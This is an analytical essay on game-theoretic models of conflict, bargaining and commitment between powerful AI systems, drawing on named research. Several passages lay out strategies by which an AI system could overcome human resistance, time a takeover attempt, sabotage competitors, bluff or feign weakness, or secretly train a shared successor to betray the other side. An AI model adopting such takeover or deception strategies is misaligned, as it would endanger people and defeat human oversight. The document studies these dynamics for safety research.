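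Doubt about being ahead does little to prevent an attack if a laggard would be unlikely to defend itself in time. A system that knows it is ahead attacks whenever v is below 1. If it is only 50% sure, attacking is worth 0.5. If a laggard's defence would work 80% of the time, defending is worth 0.5v + 0.5 × 0.8v = 0.9v, so the system defends if v is above about 0.56. If a laggard's defence would work only 8% of the time, the most that the 0.92 example allows, defending is worth 0.54v, so the system attacks unless v is above about 0.93.

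Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest that making AI systems less certain about their position and their opponents' abilities could prevent attacks. In bargaining theory, however, uncertainty about strength can also cause war. The effect depends on what each system believes. If each thinks it has a 50% chance of being ahead, both have some reason to defend. If poor information leaves each 80% sure that it is ahead, both may attack. In the example with the more reliable defence, each would then attack unless v was above about 0.83. Goldstein expects the difficulty of measuring AI capabilities to contribute to information failures between humans and AI, and the same difficulty could leave two AI systems overconfident.

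In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, having more competitors also favours defence over attack. A system that wants to be the only survivor has to defeat all of them, which may require it to divide its resources between several attacks. If it has a 92% chance of defeating each opponent and the outcomes are independent, its chance of defeating all of them is about 66% with five opponents and 43% with ten. Each competitor is also another possible attacker, which makes a defence that works against all of them more valuable.

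### Whether the two systems could bargain instead

The Lag-Attack-Defense model assumes the systems will not settle their conflict by bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this assumption by arguing that private information and commitment problems, Fearon's two main explanations for war, would both affect AI systems. They see no reason for the laggard to concede, since the leader would still gain by attacking afterwards.

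That last claim is true if an attack is certain to succeed and the leader loses nothing by fighting, as in the basic model. The leader then expects to win the whole prize, so no concession can satisfy it. But suppose its chance of winning is 0.92 and it would lose 0.05 of the prize by fighting. It then expects 0.87 from an attack, so it would do better to accept 0.9 from a laggard that can still fight.

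Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also argue that concessions would only give the leader more reason to attack later. They expect the leader's chance of winning to stay the same or rise if both systems' capabilities grow at least linearly. That is true if the chance of winning depends only on the difference between their capabilities. In the ratio form of the contest success function, a fixed lead matters less as both systems grow, so the leader's chance falls towards 0.5.

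The basic model contains a stronger argument against bargaining. Once the laggard completes its defence, the leader can no longer defeat it. With a lag of 2 days, an attack time of 5 and a defence time of 10, the leader must begin its attack within 7 days of becoming able to plan one. The laggard might promise to keep paying the leader after that, but it would have no reason to do so once it was safe. This is the commitment problem that a coming shift in power creates, and the leader would need payment that the laggard could not take back.

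Trade could make an agreement possible. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a leader with much to gain from trade might keep a bargain. If cooperation adds 0.5 to the prize and war would destroy that gain, the two systems have 1.5 to divide. The laggard could leave the leader 0.9, which is more than the 0.87 the leader expects from attacking, and keep 0.6 for itself. Trade would also solve the first-strike problem described at the start of this section, because the two systems together need only 1.1 to refrain from attacking.

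Enforcement could do the same by penalising whoever attacks first. In that example, a penalty of at least 0.05 would make the 0.55 to 0.45 split stable. But the penalty has to apply even if the attack succeeds. A victim cannot retaliate or stop trading once it has been disabled, so the penalty has to come from someone else or from an automatic mechanism that survives the attack.

### When competitors multiply

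A simple model from online discussions of AI risk leads to the opposite conclusion about additional competitors. It assumes that every AI system wants total control and must overcome human resistance and then fight the other AI systems. Waiting makes a system stronger but also gives new competitors time to appear. If all the systems have equal chances in that final war, each system's overall chance of success is its chance of overcoming humans divided by the number of AI systems.

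Suppose a system starts alone with a 1% chance of overcoming humans. If that chance doubles every year while the number of AI systems grows by 50%, the system should wait between six and seven years, until it is certain to overcome humans. Its overall chance of success is then about 7%. A faster plan can be better even if it is riskier. For example, a 50% chance of overcoming humans after three years would give the system an overall chance of about 15%.

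Now suppose the system's chance grows by 50% a year while the number of AI systems doubles. Its overall chance falls from 1% now to 0.75% after a year and keeps falling, so it should attack immediately, although it will almost certainly fail. This holds for any starting chance, so the systems that improve most slowly are the first to attack.

Such a system could instead try to sabotage the development of competitors. Suppose this takes three years, halves its own chance of overcoming humans and slows growth in the number of competitors to 20% a year. Its overall chance of success eventually rises to about 2%, twice what it would get by attacking now. If the sabotage takes six years, too many competitors exist by then, and attacking immediately is still better.

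The growth model has no option to defend, whereas a completed defence in the Lag-Attack-Defense model protects a system from all the others. That difference largely explains why more competitors encourage early attacks in the first model and defence in the second. The growth model also gives no value to anything short of total victory, so it leaves out systems that would accept a secure share. Other systems might unite against any system that seemed close to winning, which would make an early attack even less likely to succeed.

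### How much betrayal has to gain

The same online discussion argues that AI systems could not cooperate for long, even against humans. It illustrates this with two systems that can either attack each other or wait and grow stronger together. The payoffs are invented percentages for each system's chance of final victory.

| | Second system waits | Second system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| First system waits | 50, 50 | 10, 51 |
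| First system attacks | 51, 10 | 20, 20 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but attacking a system that waits raises the attacker's chance of success by only one percentage point, from 50 to 51 percent. If attacking carries a penalty of more than one point, neither system gains by attacking while the other waits, so mutual waiting becomes an equilibrium.

Mutual attack is still an equilibrium unless the penalty is above ten points, because a system that waits while the other attacks gets only 10. A small penalty therefore makes peace possible, but only if each system is quite confident that the other will wait. With a penalty of two points, a system should wait only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below about 11%. With a penalty of five points, the limit rises to about 44%.

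The risk of detection could deter betrayal as a penalty would, but without an enforcer. This would avoid the objection that only another powerful AI could impose a penalty, and that it would want to destroy both systems. Suppose the intended victim sometimes notices the preparations and attacks at the same time, so that each gets 20. Betrayal is then worth less than waiting if the chance of detection is above about 3%. If a successful betrayal gave the attacker an 80% chance of final victory instead of 51%, the chance of detection would have to be above 50% for waiting to be better.

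## When the technology is hidden or unproven

An AI system may claim to have a tipping technology that its rival has never seen. Conceding is the rival's better choice if the claim is true, but conceding to a false claim gives away resources the rival could have kept. A rival that weighs these risks sensibly will sometimes reject a true claim and start a war that both sides would rather have avoided.

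### A safe offer or a gamble

Suppose an AI system claims to have the technology, and its rival doesn't know whether the claim is true. They are bargaining over a prize worth 1. The system would win a fight with probability 0.9 if it has the technology and 0.5 if it is bluffing, and each side loses 0.05 by fighting. It therefore expects 0.85 from a fight if it has the technology and 0.45 if it doesn't. The rival makes a single offer, and the system either accepts it or fights.

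Only two offers are worth considering. Both a real holder and a bluffer will accept 0.85, but only a bluffer will accept 0.45. An offer in between gives a bluffer more than it needs and still leads to war with a real holder. The table shows what the rival can expect to get.

| Rival's offer | If the technology exists | If the holder is bluffing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.45 | 0.05, after a war | 0.55 |

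Let q be the probability the rival assigns to the technology existing. The low offer is worth 0.05q + 0.55(1 − q) to the rival, which is more than the safe offer's 0.15 whenever q is below 0.8. The rival therefore makes the low offer unless it is at least 80% sure that the technology exists, and war follows if the technology does exist. If the rival's beliefs are accurate, war is most likely when q is just below 0.8. The chance of war is 10% at q = 0.1 and 79% at q = 0.79. At q = 0.81 the rival makes the safe offer and there is no war.

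The threshold depends on what the rival gains by calling a bluff (0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40) and what it loses by fighting a real holder (0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10). If each side lost only 0.01 by fighting, the rival would gamble unless it was at least 95% sure that the other side had the technology. A stronger technology also raises the threshold, because the rival gains more by calling a bluff. If the technology raised the holder's chance of winning only to 0.6, the rival would make the safe offer once it was 50% sure.

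Fearon finds the same trade-off when a side can choose from a continuous range of demands. A larger demand gains more if the opponent gives in but makes war more likely, and under very broad conditions the best demand carries some risk of war. This can happen even if both sides agree on who would win, because one side may not know how much the other would lose by fighting.

### Claims that a bluffer can also make

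The holder can't convince its rival just by announcing that it has the technology. If the rival believed such announcements and offered 0.85, a bluffer would gain 0.4 by making one, so every bluffer would make the same claim and the rival would learn nothing from it. Fearon proves more generally that if an announcement doesn't itself change the sender's payoff, the other side makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war stays the same.

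He gives an example from July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

A claim is more convincing if a bluffer would be worse off making it. In this example, a side can't prove its claim simply by wasting resources. If the two sides split the gains from avoiding war equally, a side that has the technology and is believed gets 0.90, only 0.05 more than it expects from fighting. A bluffer gets 0.90 if it is believed and 0.50 if it is not, so it would waste up to eight times as much to be believed as a real holder would.

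A credible signal has to hurt mainly bluffers, and a risk of war does this because they do worse in a war. Suppose the side claiming to have the technology now makes the demand. It can get 0.95 from a rival that is certain the technology exists and 0.55 from one that is certain it doesn't. If the rival refuses the higher demand 80% of the time, a bluffer has no reason to make it, because its expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.55, where 0.45 is its payoff from war. A real holder still makes the demand because it expects 0.87. The demand then proves that the technology exists, but it leads to war four times out of five.

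Fearon warns that costly signals can increase the risk of war, and they can do so here. Without them, a rival already 90% sure that the other side had the technology would have conceded 0.91 to anyone who claimed to have it, and there would have been no war.

A holder might instead prove its strength by weakening itself. *Signaling strength with handicaps* (2022) uses a bargaining model to show that strong states can reduce the risk of war this way without reducing their demands, because they fight better with a handicap than weak states do. Suppose giving up most ordinary weapons lowers a real holder's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.89 and a bluffer's from 0.5 to 0.1. The real holder now demands 0.94, and a bluffer that gave up the same weapons and made the same demand would expect only 0.05 if the rival refused. The rival can then discourage bluffing by refusing about 44% of the time,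 compared with 80% before. This works only if the tipping technology doesn't depend on the weapons the holder gives up.

### Why a real holder may refuse to prove it

A demonstration would be better evidence than any claim. If demonstrations had no downside and systems that really had the technology gained even slightly from being believed, all of them would give one, and the rival could treat any system that refused as a bluffer. But a demonstration can show the rival what to defend against. For example, if a cyberweapon depends on an unknown security flaw, the rival can fix the flaw once it has seen the weapon work.

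Suppose a demonstration lets the rival prepare and reduces the holder's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.7. The holder then expects 0.65 from fighting, and if the rival makes the offer, it will offer no more than that. The holder can expect 0.85 if it fights without demonstrating first. Even if the holder could dictate terms after the demonstration, it would get at most 0.75, because the rival would expect 0.25 from fighting. The holder can gain by demonstrating only if this lowers its chance of winning by less than 0.1, the two sides' combined loss from fighting. In this example, real holders and bluffers both refuse to demonstrate, so the rival learns nothing from a refusal.

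Fearon describes Japan as being in this position before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders thought their army could almost certainly defeat Japan's, but Japan's chief of staff put its chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply told them this, and explaining its war plan could have made the plan less likely to succeed.

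A strong side may even pretend to be weak. In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev (2010) tries to explain why China hid its preparations to enter the Korean War in 1950, although it wanted to deter American-led forces from taking over North Korea. In late November the American command estimated that it faced no more than about 70,000 Chinese troops. China had moved in more than 300,000, and their counterattack defeated the American-led offensive. An open build-up might have deterred the offensive, but it would have exposed the Chinese army to superior air power.

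In Slantchev's model, one side makes a demand, and the other can reject it and then prepare for war. A large demand is evidence of strength, so it gives the opponent a reason to prepare. Suppose again that the holder's chance of winning falls from 0.9 to 0.7 if the rival prepares. Preparing lowers the rival's payoff by 0.1 and is useless against a system without the technology. The rival initially thinks the technology is 75% likely to exist.

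The model then has an equilibrium in which a system without the technology demands 0.75. A system with the technology demands 0.75 one-third of the time and 0.85 otherwise, so the lower demand doesn't prove that the technology is missing. The rival always accepts 0.75, but accepts 0.85 only half the time and otherwise prepares and fights. A system with the technology has an expected payoff of 0.75 from either demand, and the overall chance of war is 25%.

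If preparing reduces the rival's payoff by only 0.02, the rival prepares on much weaker suspicion, and a real holder feigns weakness only about 4% of the time. The modest demand is then 0.59, less than the 0.65 a real holder expects from fighting a prepared rival. The holder makes this demand only because the rival may refuse it and fight unprepared. Slantchev interprets such a demand as an attempt to lure an overconfident opponent into war.

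*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) describes a related reason for silence. Suppose a state is determined to fight for what it wants, and thinks its opponent is also determined but doesn't realise that the state is. If the state showed its determination, the opponent would probably prepare for war, so the state may say nothing, even when a clear signal would have prevented the war.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* gives commitment problems more weight than private information as a cause of war. Here the two are hard to separate. The holder keeps its technology secret because the rival can't credibly promise not to prepare for an attack after seeing it. If it could, both sides would prefer a settlement to a surprise attack, as long as the holder's share was between 0.85 and 0.95.

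### Revealing information only to a side that cannot exploit it

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study agents that can make such promises. They start with a dispute over territory in which one country doesn't know whether the other's army is weak or strong. Inspectors could find out, but they would also learn where a weak point is, which would make a sneak attack possible. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection, even if this leads to a war that inspection would have prevented.

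In the general setup, each side learns its private information and then chooses a device, such as a computer program, that determines whether to reveal the information and how to act. Both decisions can depend on the other side's device. In one equilibrium, a device reveals its owner's information only to a device that will do the same and carry out the agreed settlement. If one side chooses any other device, the other side punishes it and reveals nothing.

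In the running example, suppose the rival thinks the technology is 50% likely to exist. Without disclosure, the rival makes the low offer and expects 0.30. The two sides' devices could instead give a real holder 0.87 and a bluffer 0.47. Each would get 0.02 more than without disclosure, and the rival would expect 0.33. The rival's device would learn whether the technology exists but could not use that information to prepare a defence.

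This agreement would fail if the rival had to take the holder's word, because a bluffer would claim the technology to get 0.87 instead of 0.47. Forges (2013) studied commitments without disclosure and covered only agreements in which nobody gains by lying. DiGiovanni and Clifton remove this limit by assuming that a side can withhold information but cannot fake it. They prove that any feasible outcome can then be an equilibrium, provided each side, knowing its own information, expects at least as much as it would get if the other side punished it as severely as possible.

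The theorem shows which agreements are possible but doesn't predict which one the two sides will choose. If the rival is 90% sure that the technology exists, it makes the safe offer without disclosure. A bluffer then gets 0.85, so it would much rather keep this arrangement than reveal the truth and get 0.47. But the rival's device could also be set to fight a holder that reveals nothing, which would leave a bluffer with 0.45, so both outcomes can be equilibria. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that the two sides would still have to coordinate on one of several agreements that each might consider fair.

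Their first version works only if each side uses exactly the device the other expects, so they also design a program that can cooperate with differently written programs. It usually simulates the other program to check whether that program would reveal its information and keep to the agreement. With a small probability it cooperates without checking, so that the two programs don't simulate each other forever. An opponent can exploit this slightly. If the program skips the check 1% of the time and the whole prize is the most anyone can win, the opponent can gain at most about 2% of the prize by cheating.

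DiGiovanni and Clifton say that their result requires more transparency and a greater ability to make commitments than AI systems or human institutions currently have. Each side would have to prove that the program it showed controlled its behaviour, and the program might reveal the secret. They suggest that copies of the two systems could inspect each other inside a secure box, which would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out forbidden information. They also doubt that AI systems trained separately could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had planned for it. Their result covers a single interaction, so it doesn't show how the holder could stop the rival from using the information years later.

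### When nobody can measure the technology

An AI system may not know how well its own technology would work in a war, in which case it can't reveal this to its rival. Goldstein argues that AI capabilities are unusually hard to measure and that this makes miscalculation more likely. He writes about war between AI systems and humans, so some of his reasons apply better than others to conflict between two AI systems.

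Several of Goldstein's reasons also apply to a conflict between two AI systems. There is no obvious way to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war, and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. A system that behaves predictably in tests may also act differently in a new setting. Goldstein also points out that humans and AI systems have different physical weaknesses and make decisions at very different speeds, but this would probably matter less between two AI systems.

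Goldstein recognises that difficulty alone doesn't cause war, because two equally uncertain sides may still agree about the odds. He gives three reasons why humans and AI systems might not:

- They may analyse the same evidence in different ways.
- Humans may be overconfident because they see AI systems as servants and not as opponents to bargain with.
- Bluffing may have more effect than usual when nobody can measure an AI system's capabilities well.

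The first reason would be weaker for two AI systems with similar training. Fearon adds that fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so any disagreement must come from private information or limits on their reasoning. The second reason is specific to humans. The third also applies to AI systems, because a rival that cannot test a claim has to rely more on what it already believes.

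An unproven technology can cause a war even if neither side is bluffing. Suppose the holder would win with probability 0.9 if the technology works and 0.5 if it fails, and each side loses 0.05 of the value at stake by fighting. The holder thinks the technology is 90% likely to work, so it puts its chance of winning at 0.86 and demands a share of at least 0.81. The rival thinks the technology is only 50% likely to work, so it puts the holder's chance at 0.70 and will give at most 0.75. A settlement is possible only if their estimates of the chance that the technology works differ by no more than 25 percentage points. A joint test might narrow the gap, but it could also show the rival how to defend itself.

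### Knowing a competitor's progress

Learning which system is ahead can make both sides more cautious or more reckless. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful military technology. Each has a given research capability and can sacrifice some performance in the race to make the technology safer. The winner then uses the technology, which may cause a disaster for both states if the winner neglected safety.

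Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which two states know neither side's capability, only their own, or both. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while those that discover they are close neglect safety to win. In the extreme case, the state with the better performance always wins. Suppose also that losing is 90% as bad as a disaster, and that full safety uses up one unit of performance. The chance of disaster is then 50% if both states know that the leader is 0.45 units ahead in capability, and 90% if they know the lead is only 0.09 units.

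Public information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead in performance greatly improves a state's chance of winning. In an example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information becomes more dangerous once a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of victory. States that don't know their own capability never face more risk than states that know only their own, because they can't tell whether neglecting safety would help them.

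Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with historical cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rapidly built up its own arsenal, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and Khrushchev had acknowledged that he was bluffing. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they are not an independent test of it.

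In the model, disasters come from unsafe technology, and neither state can attack the other or offer it a settlement. Applying the results to two AI systems is conjecture, but they suggest that the effect of demonstrating the technology would depend on how far ahead the holder was. A rival that learned it was far behind might stop competing and concede, while one that learned it was close might rush its own version into use, especially if it could predict how much more computing power it needed to catch up.

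## Making promises bind, and the danger of binding threats

A rival that would otherwise attack may wait if a commitment device will stop the technology's holder from breaking its word later. The device only has to make betrayal unprofitable, and early payments to the rival make this easier. But the same device can also make threats binding, and two AI systems that each commit to a threat can end up in a war that both wanted to avoid.

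### How large a penalty has to be

In the two-round example, if the rival attacks now, it expects 1.15 and the holder expects 0.75. Both would do better with a 60:40 split in each round, which would give the rival 1.2 and the holder 0.8. But once its technology works, the holder can take the whole second prize instead of the 0.4 it agreed to. It would gain 0.6 by breaking its promise, so a device that makes the promise binding has to impose a penalty of at least 0.6.

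If the rival gets the whole first prize, it needs only 0.15 of the second to do as well as it would by attacking. The holder then gains 0.15 by breaking its promise, so a penalty of 0.15 is enough to deter this.

Giving the rival more of its share early also lets it tolerate more doubt about the holder. The rival can take all of the first prize and 0.2 of the second, which keeps the totals at 1.2 for the rival and 0.8 for the holder.

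| Rival's share of each prize | Penalty needed | Rival's total if the holder cheats | Highest chance of cheating the rival can accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, then 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 8% |
| 1, then 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 25% |

These penalties are large enough only if the holder is certain to incur them. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of escaping, they have to be twice as large. They must also remain a deterrent after the technology works, when the holder may be far richer and harder to punish.

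### Signals, deposits and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest examine several devices of this kind for states rather than AI systems. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage from AI to destroy their independence. In their basic model, as in the two-round example, a state keeps a promise of restraint only if breaking it would bring losses at least as large as the gains.

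They describe two problems that make this hard. The power shift problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain a state today may mean little to it once it dominates the others. The type shift problem is that the state's intentions may change, because new leaders take over or because dominance becomes tempting once it is within reach. In their model, an adversary holds back only if the chance of such a change is no greater than the adversary's loss from fighting now divided by its loss from being dominated later. The same rule produces the limits of 8% and 25% in the table.

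Wasting resources to show good faith doesn't help. Suppose the rival would trust a holder that made some sacrifice before round one, and that the deal gives the rival all of the first prize and 0.2 of the second. A holder that plans to keep this promise expects 0.8, against 0.75 from a war, so it would sacrifice up to 0.05. A holder that plans to cheat expects 1.00, so it would sacrifice up to 0.25. Patell and Guest prove a similar result for any loss that a state bears regardless of what it does later. An aggressive state gains more than a restrained one by avoiding an early war, so it will always be willing to sacrifice as much.

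A state that breaks a public promise risks its reputation. But voters may not punish a leader for cheating a foreign adversary, and a state that dominates the world may not need other countries' trust.

Patell and Guest see more promise in escrow, in which a third party holds a deposit and returns it only if the state keeps its promise. If the third party returns the deposit on a fixed date, the state can wait until then before cheating. They therefore suggest depositing something the state can go on using, such as AI chips located in a country it doesn't control and operated remotely. The deposit would also have to keep its value in a much richer world, so they consider increasing it over time or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts. A dominant state might try to seize the deposit. The third party could reduce this risk by destroying the deposit at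 the first sign of an attack, so that the state would have to strike two targets at once.

An AI holder could make a similar arrangement by running part of its computation on chips that a third party controlled. Under the second agreement in the table, access to those chips would have to be worth at least 0.2 of the second prize to the holder after its technology worked. It is uncertain whether any third party could guard the chips against such a holder.

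Automatic degradation would need no third party. If sensors detected that a state had launched a first strike, the system would lock or destroy some of that state's most important assets, for example by cutting the power to its military data centres. Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Under that agreement, a complaint of serious non-compliance started a countdown, after which United Nations sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. An automatic device could do great harm if it went off by mistake, and an adversary might set it off with false evidence.

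A device that responded only to attacks would miss the betrayal in the two-round example, where the holder takes the whole second prize without attacking. The device would have to detect that the holder had taken more than its agreed share and respond to that alone.

The strongest measures that Patell and Guest discuss are foreclosure guarantees, which would make the betrayal impossible. One version is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attack. Its designers would have to prevent either side from faking an attack or hiding one from it, so a weapon that works only within a certain area might be easier to trust. Another version is an AI system that lacks dangerous abilities or refuses to use them. But an AI without such abilities could still do general research that leads to a weapon, and anyone with access to a model's weights can easily undo its training to refuse. An AI that kept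 the guarantee might also help build a successor that did not.

Patell and Guest conclude that a state will find it hard to prove its restraint to an adversary who is certain that the state will gain a decisive advantage and that the state wants to use it. A less certain adversary needs less reassurance and may need the promise to last only until it catches up.

### Programs that read each other's code

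AI systems might also bind themselves by acting through programs that the other side can read. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept of program equilibrium in 2004. Each player submits a program that takes the other program's code as input and determines that player's action. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines an equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could do better by replacing its own.

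In the Prisoner's Dilemma version of the fight-or-concede game, each side gets 0.4 if both fight and 0.5 if both concede, but fighting is better whatever the other side does. Suppose both systems hand over the same program, which concedes if the other program is identical to it and fights otherwise. Both concede and get 0.5. If one system hands over any other program, its opponent fights, and it gets at most 0.4. Neither can gain by switching, so the two can cooperate even if they meet only once.

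This program fails if the other side's code differs by a single character. A more flexible program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* analyses how eight simple programs behave against each other, with proofs that the software Lean can check, some written by people and others by an AI agent. For programs too complicated to analyse this way, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of the other side's code. An approximate reading is easier to obtain than a proof but gives a weaker guarantee.

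Programs of this kind can support any possible outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure alone. This is also a weakness, because the theory doesn't determine which of these outcomes the two sides will choose. In the bargaining examples, a program could enforce a 0.65 share for the holder as easily as a 0.75 share, so the two systems would still have to agree on one.

### A shared successor or an outside enforcer

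A program binds its owner only while the owner can't replace it. In the two-round example, the holder would want to replace its program as soon as its technology worked. The two systems could prevent this by handing the disputed resources and weapons to a new AI system they build together, so the holder would no longer have the power to break the agreement.

The new system would need a goal that reflects the deal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser agree that a tenth of the resources should go into paperclips and the rest into pencils. If their successor maximised a weighted sum of the two products, it would put everything into whichever gave it more value per unit of resources, and one of the original systems would get nothing. The successor could instead maximise

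paperclips^0.1 × pencils^0.9,

which leads it to divide the resources in exactly the agreed proportion. A weighted sum works better if each original system values extra resources less as it gets more. If both value their shares at the square root, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 also produce a split of 0.1 to 0.9.

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* associates merged goals with an older picture of AI, in which a system's goals are written in a compact form that others can read. Systems that learn their behaviour in training may have no such description to merge. They might have to write a treaty in ordinary language and train a successor to follow it, which leaves more room for dispute about whether the training succeeded.

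Another possibility is to keep both systems and put a third one in charge of enforcement. The American states did something similar when they gave a federal government control over armed force. An AI enforcer might follow the same rules for as long as it existed, whereas human institutions change with the people who run them. The enforcer could also punish an attacker whose victim could no longer retaliate.

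Both systems may hesitate to create something that powerful. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes a weaker arbitrator that would only check whether a system meant to keep its promises. If both systems helped to build it, neither could easily bias it. But the arbitrator might need far more computing power than either system had to understand them, and even that might not be enough. Humans, for example, have vastly more neurons than the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302, but researchers still can't explain most of the worm's behaviour after years of studying a complete map of its connections.

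In the two-round example, an enforcer or arbitrator would be worse than war if it used up more than the 0.10 that the two systems would lose by fighting. Relying on a third system that both already trust might use up less. The holder might trust it because they share many components, which lets the holder understand it, and the rival might trust it after years of successful dealings. The third system could then vouch for each to the other.

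### Whether these tools would be reliable and ready in time

The rival may doubt that the code it has read is the code that controls the holder. One solution is to run the code on hardware that both sides guard, so that neither can change it alone. A simple device can also be easier to check than a whole AI system. The Soviet Union, for example, is thought to have built nuclear control systems that sensor readings alone could trigger.

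Even perfect inspection of the code would leave some ways to cheat. The holder could hide a copy of itself, or change something else in the outside world, before becoming transparent. Patell and Guest argue that ruling out secret AI systems might require states to track large amounts of computing hardware. Two AI systems would have to accept similar monitoring of their chips, unless the chips already belonged to an operator that both trusted.

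A jointly built successor creates a similar risk, because one side might secretly train it to favour that side later. Suppose the successor is supposed to give the rival 1.2 and the holder 0.8 over the two rounds, but sabotage would leave the victim with nothing. The rival should prefer an immediate war if it thinks the chance of sabotage by the holder is above about 4%. For the holder, the limit is about 6%. Both limits are low because war would reduce each side's payoff by only 0.05. If it reduced each payoff by 0.5, the limits would rise to about 42% and 63%.

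Time may be a bigger obstacle. Clifton worries that early AI systems may be able to fight before they can build any of these tools. Clifton adds that some systems may be so complex that predicting what they would do would require simulating them, which would take a lot of computing power.

The rival might still wait for an unfinished device. Suppose it gets the whole first prize, and the device has a 50% chance of being ready by round two. Waiting is then as good as attacking if a finished device would secure the rival 30% of the second prize. A 15% chance would be enough if the device would secure the entire second prize. But once the rival has given up its chance to attack, the holder gains if the project fails. The rival therefore needs control over the project, or a partner in it with no reason to let the work fall behind.

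### Racing to commit to a threat

A device that can bind the holder to leave its rival 0.2 can also bind the holder to fight unless it gets everything. Clifton warns that small improvements in the ability to commit could make conflict more damaging, even if perfect commitment and openness would prevent it. When threats are more credible, AI systems may make more of them and have to carry some out.

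In the game of Chicken, the first system to show that it is certain to fight gets 0.7, because its opponent does better to concede and keep 0.3 than to fight and get 0.2. If both systems commit before either sees what the other has done, they are bound to fight. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, calls the contest to commit first a commitment race.

If only one system commits, it gets 0.7 and the other gets 0.3. If both commit, each gets 0.2. If both wait, suppose they both concede and get 0.5 each. A system should therefore commit unless it thinks its opponent is more than two-thirds likely to commit at the same time. If each system puts that chance at 50%, both commit and each gets 0.2 instead of the 0.5 it would have got had both waited.

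Even fast AIs face this danger if checking a commitment takes longer than making one. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AIs, gives an example in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each build a successor that will always demand 60% of a disputed resource. If neither can immediately verify what the other has built, both may lock in the demand.

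Each AI could promise to withdraw its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But the other could exploit that promise by demanding more, so both may prefer to commit without exceptions.

A race to commit can lead to war even between systems that only want to resist bullying. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AIs commit early to punishing anyone who demands too much. One judges demands by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. Suppose both get nothing from a war, the holder's gain is proportional to its share of the prize, and the rival's gain is the square root of its share. The first rule gives the rival 0.33 of the prize and the second gives it 0.38. If the holder has committed to the first rule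 and the rival to the second, they fight over 0.05 of the prize.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems might not foresee such an outcome, because a race rewards them for committing before they have thought carefully. People rarely carry out devastating threats, but he argues that an AI could make a lifelong commitment by changing its own code, and might be harder to retaliate against than a human. He is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, and his argument is informal.

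A system might escape the pressure by refusing to look at its opponent's commitments. A rival that knows the holder will not see a threat gains nothing by committing to one first. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 forum post, describes AIs that can open or close channels of information and make partial commitments, such as a promise never to accept less than half, before they settle on a full bargaining program. Closing a channel can protect a system until it can make a more sophisticated commitment. But both systems may close their channels and then lock in conflicting demands.

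In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed a solution that also relied on committing without first predicting the other side. Within days, its author reported a possibly fatal flaw and claimed only that the proposal could stop a small conflict between commitments from becoming a disaster.

A reader's comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* shows how limited punishment could do this. Suppose each side has committed to taking 51%, but each takes half. Each then destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so the dispute destroys only 6% of the prize. The same rule destroys much more when the demands are further apart. If each side demanded 60%, both would end up with 20%.

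### Keeping the demands but reducing the damage

Two systems that might make incompatible demands could agree beforehand to make the resulting conflict less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how they bargain that leaves neither worse off, whatever each would have done otherwise, and sometimes makes at least one better off. The systems don't have to agree on what is fair or who would have backed down.

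*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two sides that would go to war over territory. The two sides could instead tell their delegates to accept the result of a lottery with the same odds as the war, as in Powell's example. A safe Pareto improvement need not bring peace, since two AIs that were going to fight with doomsday devices could agree to fight without them.

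But if war becomes less damaging, each side has less reason to avoid it. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) deal with this by preserving the original game's incentives. In their version of Chicken, each player can dare or swerve. The table lists the first player's payoff first.

| Choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
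| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
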